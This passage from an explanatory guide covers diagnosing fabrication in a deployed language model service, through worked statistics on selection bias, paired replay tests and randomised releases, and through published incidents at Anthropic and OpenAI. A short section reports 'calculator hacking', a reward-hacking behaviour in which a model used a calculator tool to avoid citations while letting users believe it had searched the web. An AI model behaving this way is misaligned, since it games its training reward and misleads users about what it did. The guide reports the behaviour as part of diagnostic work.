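The measured failure rate is eight times as high for vague questions, yet an employee who asks one is no more likely to receive an invented clause than an employee who asks a specific question. The higher rate correctly describes how far to trust a clause number in an answer to a vague question, but it is no reason to discourage vague questions. The sign of this error is a denominator that depends on the model's output. Counting every request in the denominator, including those whose answers the detector skips, corrects it.

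In a conversation, an earlier output can affect the next request. If the model invents a clause in its second answer, the employee may paste in more of the contract to correct it, so the third request is long because of the fabrication. If the model then repeats the invention, the log contains a long request that failed, even though its length did not contribute to the failure. Comparing only first turns avoids this problem but ignores what happens later.

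### Which requests reach the analysis

A team may also see only some of the requests, because it reads only those that users complained about or because some users did not consent to the use of their data. If both the feature and the outcome affect which requests the team sees, they can be associated in that sample even if they are not associated across all requests.

Suppose that length has no effect, that 2% of all answers contain a fabrication, and that the team reviews the answers after which employees retried. Half of the fabrications lead to a retry. Employees also retry after some sound answers, more often when the document is long, because those answers arrive slowly:

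| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Retries after a fabrication | 50% | 50% |
| Retries after a sound answer | 1% | 5% |
| Fabrications among the reviewed answers | 50.5% | 16.9% |

Short requests now appear to fail three times as often as long ones. This false difference arises only because request length also affects retries. If employees retried equally often after sound answers to short and long requests, the two shares would be the same. Excluding all retried answers would not solve the problem, because it would roughly halve both measured rates.

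*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mechanism. In a simplified version of British testing in spring 2020, laboratories tested health workers regardless of symptoms and other people only if they were ill enough for hospital. Among those tested, health workers would then seem to get milder disease, even if their exposure to the virus made it worse.

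An association that varies widely between samples may result from how the samples were selected. Griffith and colleagues recount a study based on a symptom-tracking app, in which users of a common type of blood-pressure drug were twice as likely to report Covid-19. In an earlier, smaller set of the app's data, the odds ratio had been above four. Among people who had taken a test, the drug appeared mildly protective. The researchers found that selection into the app's data was enough to explain the association. A team can make the same comparison by estimating a feature's effect separately among complaints, retries and a random sample. If the estimates differ widely, the first thing to examine is how requests entered each group.

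Griffith and colleagues consider careful sampling from the start the best remedy, because later corrections depend on knowing what influenced selection. A random sample of the whole log avoids selection by complaint or retry, but not by consent. The team could compare consenting and non-consenting users on features it may lawfully count for both, such as length and template, but it still would not know whether the two groups' failure rates differ. It also cannot assume that selection and confounding cancel out. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* points out that both can be present at once, and that each can weaken, inflate or reverse an estimated effect.

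Predicting fabrications is less demanding than identifying their causes, because a feature can predict fabrications without causing them. Griffith and colleagues note that confounding can even improve a prediction, and that selection does little harm as long as new cases reach the analyst the same way the old ones did. A predictor built from complaints may therefore work well on next month's complaints but badly on the full traffic.

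### Several causes, several symptoms

Even a sound comparison can mislead a team that expects to find a single cause. In the earlier example, 96 requests led the model to cite a clause past the end of the contract. Suppose 60 of them concern contracts that lost their last page in scanning, and in the other 36 the model copied a clause number from an example in the template. Comparing all 96 with correct answers mixes the two patterns and makes each harder to detect. If the team repairs the scans, 36 failures remain, and the team may conclude that the repair only partly worked, when it fully removed one of two causes. Reading the failures and grouping them by what their requests have in common can reveal that there are two causes before anyone attempts a repair.

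OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding product Codex had become worse, and found no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team believed several smaller faults had combined with changes in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged.

One cause can also produce different symptoms in different slices. If a software update stops attachments from reaching the model, the model may invent a notice period under the extraction template, give a general account of the law under the open-question template, and make up a whole contract under the report template. A detector for invented clauses would catch only some of these failures, and three teams might investigate what look like unrelated problems. The best clue to the shared cause is that the failures start at the same time, which is easier to see on a chart that shows all failure types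 together and marks the dates of changes.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Both problems occurred together when the routing fault described earlier overlapped with two others at Anthropic in August and early September 2025. The incident concerned degraded answers in general, not fabrication in particular, so it is evidence about diagnosis and not about what makes models invent things. The three faults were:

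| Fault | Models affected | Share of requests | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for inputs of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Poorer answers |
| Misconfigured servers gave high probability to unsuitable tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
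| A compiler bug made the choice of the next token unreliable | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | Inconsistent; the same prompt could work once and then fail |

Routing made the effects very uneven. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The second and third faults did not affect customers who reached the models through other companies' platforms. Users' reports therefore contradicted one another even though all of them could be accurate.

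The total failure rate would have shown little of this. If a similar fault doubled the invented service's failure rate of 1.014% for the requests it affected, the total would rise to 1.02% with 0.8% of requests affected. With 16% affected, it would rise to 1.18%, still below the control chart's limit of 1.31%. Breaking the rate down by input length might also have been misleading. The change that made the fault worse sent more short requests to the wrong servers, so short requests could have looked worse than long ones when the problem was the routing.

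Anthropic says its routine evaluations missed the faults partly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final result may not detect it. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the same day as the routine load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Users' reports of specific changes also helped it isolate the faults.

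The compiler bug also shows that a symptom can disappear while its cause remains. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding.

Anthropic reported a similar episode in April 2026. Three changes to Claude Code had each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. One was a system prompt instruction to write less, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the model worse at coding. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

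### The case for aggregate rates

The total failure rate is still the right number for several decisions. Users received 1,014 fabrications in 100,000 requests, whatever the causes, and a company needs that figure to decide how much checking to pay for. The total rate is also much more precise than the rates for small slices, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for long open questions.

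Averages over very different requests can also support causal conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate in which some philosophers held that a cause must have the same kind of effect in every context, while John Dupré defended average effects. Differences between slices can produce a reversal only if the slices are also correlated with the feature. If a change lowers the failure rate in every slice without changing the traffic mix, the overall rate must fall too.

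The total failure rate is therefore a fair way to compare two releases that answer the same requests, since the mix is the same for both. It correctly measures the overall effect of switching for that traffic, but it can hide that the new release is better on extraction and worse on open questions. The rates by template show which users would gain or lose from the switch.

The total at a fixed mix can also show whether failures fell after a fix, but the team has to allow for how it chose what to fix. Suppose that 100 templates all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the team checks 100 outputs from each. There is an 84% chance that at least one template produces four or more failures. If the team rewrites that template, its observed rate will probably fall back towards 1% next month even if the rewrite did nothing.

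## Testing whether a feature causes the failure

A team that suspects that a feature causes fabrication can edit that feature in logged requests, replay them and see whether fabrications become rarer. This avoids most confounding because the edited and original requests are otherwise identical. The experiment is slow, so it helps to choose the slice of requests carefully, read some cases first and decide in advance which edit would distinguish between the possible explanations.

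### Choosing a slice

Ranking slices by the ratio of their failure rate to everyone else's favours small slices. Ranking them by *excess failures* shows how much a repair might achieve:

excess failures = failures − requests × comparison rate

The comparison rate comes from similar requests without the feature. In the invented service, the month's log gives two slices already discussed and a new one, short open questions that reached the model with an empty document field:

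| Slice | Failures | Comparison rate | Ratio | Excess failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions with an empty field | 12 of 100 (12%) | 1.97% | 6.1 | 10 |
| Long open questions | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) | 2.0% | 1.5 | 40 |
| Long extractions | 162 of 54,000 (0.3%) | 0.2% | 1.5 | 54 |

The empty field has by far the highest ratio, but repairing it would prevent only about 10 failures a month. Long extractions have the most excess failures because they are so common. These figures assume that the feature causes the whole gap, and they are imprecise. For long open questions, the confidence interval calculated earlier gives a range of 18 to 62 excess failures.

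The ratio is still useful for deciding which failures to read. About 10 of the 12 failures with an empty field are excess, so nearly every one should show the problem, whereas 80 of the 120 failures among long open questions would probably have happened anyway. The number of requests needed for a test also matters. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.3% from 0.2% takes about 39,000 requests per group, compared with 3,800 for 3.0% and 2.0%. The team might therefore repair the empty field at once and experiment on long open questions before long extractions.

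### Reading failures next to successes

Someone should then read the complete requests as the model received them, including the filled-in template, the document text and any retrieved passages. Each failure needs a matched success, meaning a request that got a sound answer and has the same template, a similar length and date, and preferably the same document. If 24 of 30 failed requests contain an appendix of superseded terms, but 23 of the 30 matched successes do too, the appendix probably isn't the cause.

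Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, show that examining only failures can be misleading. They asked a model to choose between two people who each matched part of a description, and measured how much a single keyword, such as an award or a field of study, swayed the choice. They measured this by replacing the model's numerical representation of the keyword with an average one. The model's preference shifted by a mean of 0.453 on the 454 questions it got wrong and 0.500 on the 612 it got right. The keywords were therefore at least as influential in the right answers, but someone who examined only the wrong ones could have concluded that influential keywords cause errors.

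### Explanations that predict different things

Reading usually leaves several plausible explanations. Each should go on paper with the result it predicts for each possible edit, before anyone runs a replay. For the long open questions, the predicted failure rates might be:

| Explanation | Remove the irrelevant text | Replace it with equally long text on another subject | Keep it, but supply the right passages by hand |
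|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the input | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Clauses that resemble the right one | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| A search that finds the wrong passages | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Harder questions about long documents | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Removing the irrelevant text can only separate question difficulty from the other three explanations as a group. It is still a sensible first test, because if the rate doesn't change, the team can drop all three and skip the other two edits. More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case the rate would fall by less than the full gap.

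### Replaying before editing

The team should first replay the requests unchanged, because a model's answers vary from run to run and many failures won't recur. Suppose the team replays the 120 logged failures unchanged and 54 fail again, then replays all 120 with an edit and 50 fail. The edit seems to have prevented 70 failures when compared with the log, but only four when compared with the unchanged replays, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

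Replays that rarely reproduce a failure are no use for testing its cause. Calculator hacking, for example, hardly appeared in the replays Williams and colleagues used to forecast GPT-5.4's rates, so an engineer testing a remedy on those replays would have seen little calculator hacking with or without the remedy.

If the replay reuses the logged passages, the experiment can't test whether text in the document causes the failure by affecting the search. A new search can test this, but its results may also differ from the logged ones because someone has updated the document collection since. The best option is to run a new search for both the original and edited versions on the same day.

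### A paired test

Suppose the team draws 2,000 long open-question requests at random, whether or not they failed in the log. For each one, a reviewer who has not seen any answer marks the text needed to answer the question and deletes what is irrelevant. The team sends the original and the shortened version to the model in random order, with the logged settings. Fabrications occur in 60 answers to the originals (3.0%) and 32 answers to the shortened versions (1.6%):

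| | Shortened: fabrication | Shortened: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: fabrication | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Original: none | 17 | 1,923 | 1,940 |
| Total | 32 | 1,968 | 2,000 |

The 15 requests that failed in both versions and the 1,923 that failed in neither say nothing about which version is better. That leaves 62 requests on which the versions differed. If the edit made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way, so about 31 would have failed only in the original. In fact 45 did, against 17 that failed only when shortened. McNemar's test measures how unusual such a split is:

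(45 − 17)² / (45 + 17) = 784 / 62 = 12.6

If there were no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 12.6 about 0.04% of the time. The failure rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.2.

The test assumes that the 62 requests are independent. If many concern the same few contracts, the evidence is weaker. With the design effect of 2.8 used earlier, the statistic would drop to about 4.5 and the p-value would rise to 0.03. Counting the distinct contracts in the 62 requests takes a few minutes and should be done before any announcement.

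Drawing the requests at random also matters, because testing only those whose originals failed would have exaggerated the effect of shortening. Of the 60 such requests, 45 (75%) succeeded after shortening. But another 17 requests failed only in the shortened version, so the overall failure rate fell by 47%.

The detector itself could also produce a difference. If it compared each answer with the version of the document that the model received, it might raise fewer false alarms on the shorter text, so it should compare both answers with the full document. With only 92 flagged answers, people can check all of them and a sample of those that passed, without knowing which version each answer came from.

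### What the result leaves open

The experiment shows that removing this text made fabrications rarer in these requests, with this model. Question difficulty can't explain the drop, because the question was the same in both versions. The shortened requests failed 1.6% of the time, close to the 2.0% for ordinary short ones, so the removed text may account for the whole gap. But the text could have contributed to fabrications in several ways. It made the input longer, pushed the relevant clause further from the question, contained clauses that resembled the right one, and gave the search more passages to choose from.

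The team can check the retrieval explanation without another experiment. In the log, 6% of requests failed when the search found the wrong passages and 1% failed when it found the right ones. At those rates, the shortened versions would fail 1.6% of the time only if the search found the wrong passages for about 12% of them, compared with 40% of the original long requests. If the figure in the replays is 35% instead, retrieval can't be the main explanation.

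Fifteen requests failed in both versions, but only one would be expected to if the versions had failed independently. Some requests are evidently prone to failure whatever surrounds the relevant clause, and these are worth reading separately.

To find out which property matters, the team needs *control edits*, which change the request just as much but leave out the suspected property. One such edit is to fill the gap with equally long text on another subject. Tong and colleagues instead altered a nearby part of the question that was as long as the keyword but named no attribute.

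In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) found that a control edit can change how a result should be interpreted. They took 111 answers that contained a wrong fact followed by further claims, replaced the wrong fact with the correct one, and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much (*p* = 0.38), so most of the improvement seems to have come from replacing the original error at all, though with so few items the correct fact could still have a modest advantage. When asked about the fact by itself, the models gave the right answer for only two of the 111 items, which is further evidence against the explanation that they knew the truth and were misled by an early error.

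### Edits that change the meaning

Deleting surplus text does not change the question, but structural edits, such as splitting a question into steps, removing an instruction or turning a paragraph into a form, often change it slightly. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses one model to rewrite prompts so that another hallucinates. One of its most frequent strategies is removing context. In one case, it turned a specific question about an angle cut into a request for a step-by-step guide to calculating and cutting roof angles. A guide contains many more claims than a single answer, and the rewritten prompt gives the model fewer facts to rely on. The paper warns that its rewrites usually stay on the same topic but do not reliably preserve the meaning.

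Even deleting text that seems irrelevant can change the correct answer. A schedule at the back of a contract may change the notice period in clause 9, and a reviewer who misses this will delete the schedule. The model's answer would then be faithful to the shortened contract but wrong about the original. To catch this, a second reviewer can read both versions and write down the correct answer for each. If the answers differ, the pair must be discarded. This decision must be made before anyone sees the model's outputs, because people who have seen them may be tempted to discard pairs with inconvenient results.

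### Two features at once

Changing one thing at a time can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. The remedy is to cross them, which means testing all four combinations. When OpenAI ran its missing-image test on GPT-5.2, some prompts had strict output requirements, for example to give only an integer, and others were more lenient. These are the shares of questions that two models tried to answer:

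| | Lenient | Strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.1% | 34.3% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54.0% | 88.8% | 34.8 points |

A team that tested the output rule on GPT-5.1 would have declared it harmless and might have kept it through the upgrade. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following the instruction ahead of admitting that the image was missing. This can explain only part of the difference between the models, since GPT-5.2 also answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1 under the lenient rules. The average effect of strict rules over both models was about 17 points, which doesn't match the effect on either one.

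Crossing features soon takes too much work, because five features with two settings each make 32 versions of every request. Tong and colleagues could neutralise every combination of the keywords in each question because their edits needed no human work. Two keywords favoured opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. This is a better clue to the errors than the strength of any single keyword, but the difference is small, and more than 70% of pairs showed no clear pattern in either group. A service team will normally do better to cross only the two features it suspects from reading cases.

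### Confirming a repair on new traffic

An edit that works in replay may not work in the live service, because the live version may differ from the one the team tested. In the paired test, a person who understood the question decided what was irrelevant, but the live service would need a program to decide, and the program would sometimes delete the clause that contains the answer. Suppose this happens in 5% of requests, and the model then invents an answer 30% of the time. The failure rate would be 0.95 × 1.6% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 3.0%, the same as before the change.

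The safest check is a randomised release. For a month, the application shortens the documents for a random half of the long open questions. Detecting a fall from 3.0% to 1.6% takes about 1,800 requests per half, and the service gets 4,000 such requests a month, so a month is just enough. Employees whose requests fall in both halves might notice the difference and change how they ask. Assigning each employee to one half avoids this but requires a larger sample.

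Testing the repair on requests made after the release also shows whether it works beyond the cases the team studied. If the team adjusts a repair several times using the same 2,000 requests, the final version will perform better on those requests than on new ones. The comparison should also include any answers that were sound before the repair but wrong after it, such as when the model now replies that the document doesn't contain the information when it does.

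### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

Few published accounts trace a behaviour from a suspicious slice to its origin. One of the fullest is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why ChatGPT had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Calling a software bug a little goblin is a figure of speech, not a fabrication, so the case is no evidence about what makes models invent things. It does show how a request-level feature can lead investigators to a cause outside the request.

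The trail began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. A second analysis then compared kinds of traffic and found that users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that adds its own system prompt, received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was therefore about 78 times as high with the setting as without it:

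(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI used the concentration of goblin mentions to test the rival explanation that the model had merely picked up a trend from the internet. If it had, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. The system prompt, which asked for playful language, did not fully explain the mentions either, because they kept increasing from one model release to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches the model to adopt a personality. In this training, the model produces many answers to the same task and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

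The investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This comparison rules out differences between tasks, but it doesn't quite show that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Scoring the same answers again with only the creature words replaced would have tested directly whether the reward favoured the words.

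The setting also explained only part of the pattern, since a third of the mentions came from users who weren't using it. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the rest. One likely route was that OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples, so each generation learned to mention goblins from the previous one. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with creature words, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

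OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. If its users had moved to other settings, about a third of the mentions would have remained. GPT-5.5 was a stronger test because it never had the Nerdy setting. It still used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. A team that had treated the setting as the cause would have expected the problem to end when OpenAI withdrew it.

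For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Doing both is sensible for users, but if the goblins disappear, that won't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI reports no training run that differed only in the reward, so the explanation rests on several consistent observations rather than a decisive experiment.

### Calculator hacking

The calculator hacking that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 is closer to fabrication. The model's calculation might be correct, but the user believed the model had searched the web when it had not.

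OpenAI classifies the behaviour as *reward hacking*, which means that a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. This attributes the behaviour to training rather than to anything users wrote, but it doesn't identify the faulty reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model learned to avoid citations. If so, calculator hacking should be rarer in requests that don't call for them. If training instead rewarded any use of the browser, the need for citations should make little difference.

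The later figures show the risk of ending an investigation too early. The measured rate roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had taken its pre-release replays as a sign that very large increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. The original cause may still have been present, or a new one may have produced the same symptom, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Retraining as a test

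The most direct way to test a suspected cause in the training data is to change the data and retrain the model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* to find out whether models get rare facts wrong because those facts are rare. They first counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

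Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers looked at how well people did on similar questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This is evidence against difficulty as an explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The models had to answer from memory, while the people could read the relevant background text, which tends to be shorter for obscure subjects.

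Kandpal and colleagues then twice trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the second run, they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document they had linked to those questions, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many linked documents before the deletion. It barely fell on those that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. The second model also had 30% less training and was slightly worse in general, so the overall loss of data may explain a little of the fall. The experiment is good evidence that models need the documents to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about how accuracy changes with the number of documents, because it removed all of a question's linked documents and never just some of them. It also measured wrong answers of every kind, not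 only fabricated ones.

Tong and colleagues have since varied how often models see a fact in training. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then further trained three small models on texts in which one person's link to a shared fact appeared more often than the other's. Because the people were fictional, the models could not have seen them in earlier training, and because the pairs mirrored each other, neither person was harder to learn. With each of four increases in the imbalance, all three models more strongly preferred the person with the more frequent link. The size of the effect varied about tenfold, from a slope of 0.054 for Llama 3.2 to 0.531 for Ministral 3. The researchers retrained only the last four layers of each model and measured its preference between two answers, so the results do not directly show how often a live service would fabricate content.

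*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses retraining to study another possible cause, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The model's accuracy on facts it already knew declined when this training included new facts, but stayed stable when it included only known ones. The paper also independently varies the number of new facts and whether they concern realistic names or random identifiers. This separates the effect of learning more facts from the effect of learning facts that resemble what the model already knows.

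Another test keeps the training data the same and changes the model. Sadi and colleagues compared small Pythia and Mamba models in pairs trained on the same texts. Pythia combines information from different parts of the input using attention, as most language models do, while Mamba uses a different mechanism. The researchers planted false statements in the input and counted how often each model repeated them. In the largest pair, 90 of 666 items misled only Pythia and 6 misled only Mamba. The mechanism clearly mattered, though the models also differed in other details. But the prompt told the models to answer only from the text, so those that repeated a falsehood were following instructions and faithfully reporting a wrong source. The result therefore doesn't apply to fabrications. On questions without supporting text, each model answered only 3 of 200 correctly.

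Few companies that use language models could run such experiments, and those that rent a model can't. But they can compare models on the same requests and report what they find to the provider.

### Acting before the cause is clear

A team often has good reason to limit the damage before it understands the failure. In the hypothetical service, a short program can withhold any answer that cites a clause past the end of the contract. Last month it would have stopped 140 such answers. If it also wrongly withheld one in 10,000 sound answers, employees would lose about 20 sound answers a month. That is a small loss, worth accepting to keep invented contract terms away from people who might act on them. The team can make this judgment without knowing whether the cause is the scans, the template or the model.

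Early action makes most sense when the harm is serious and the measure is narrow and easy to reverse. OpenAI took a measure like this to stop GPT-5.5 from bringing up goblins, because it knew the cause but could no longer change the training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI instructed the model in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same task with and without it to see its effect.

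A measure that affects every request, such as a new sentence in the system prompt, needs more caution. Anthropic's instruction to write less contributed to worse code. The team can first test the new sentence on a few thousand logged requests, which takes a day or two and may reveal new failures that would be harder to trace once the change is live.

Any stopgap can also hide evidence of the failure. If the program deletes the withheld answers, the measured failure rate drops to zero, and nobody will notice when the cause gets worse or a repair removes it. The log should keep what the model produced before the filter. For a minor fault, the team can also leave a random tenth of requests without the stopgap as a comparison. For a fault that could hurt someone, the team should make that comparison in replays, where no user sees the answers. Setting a date to switch the stopgap off in a test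 also helps, since Anthropic's workaround for the dropped tokens concealed a deeper fault for months.
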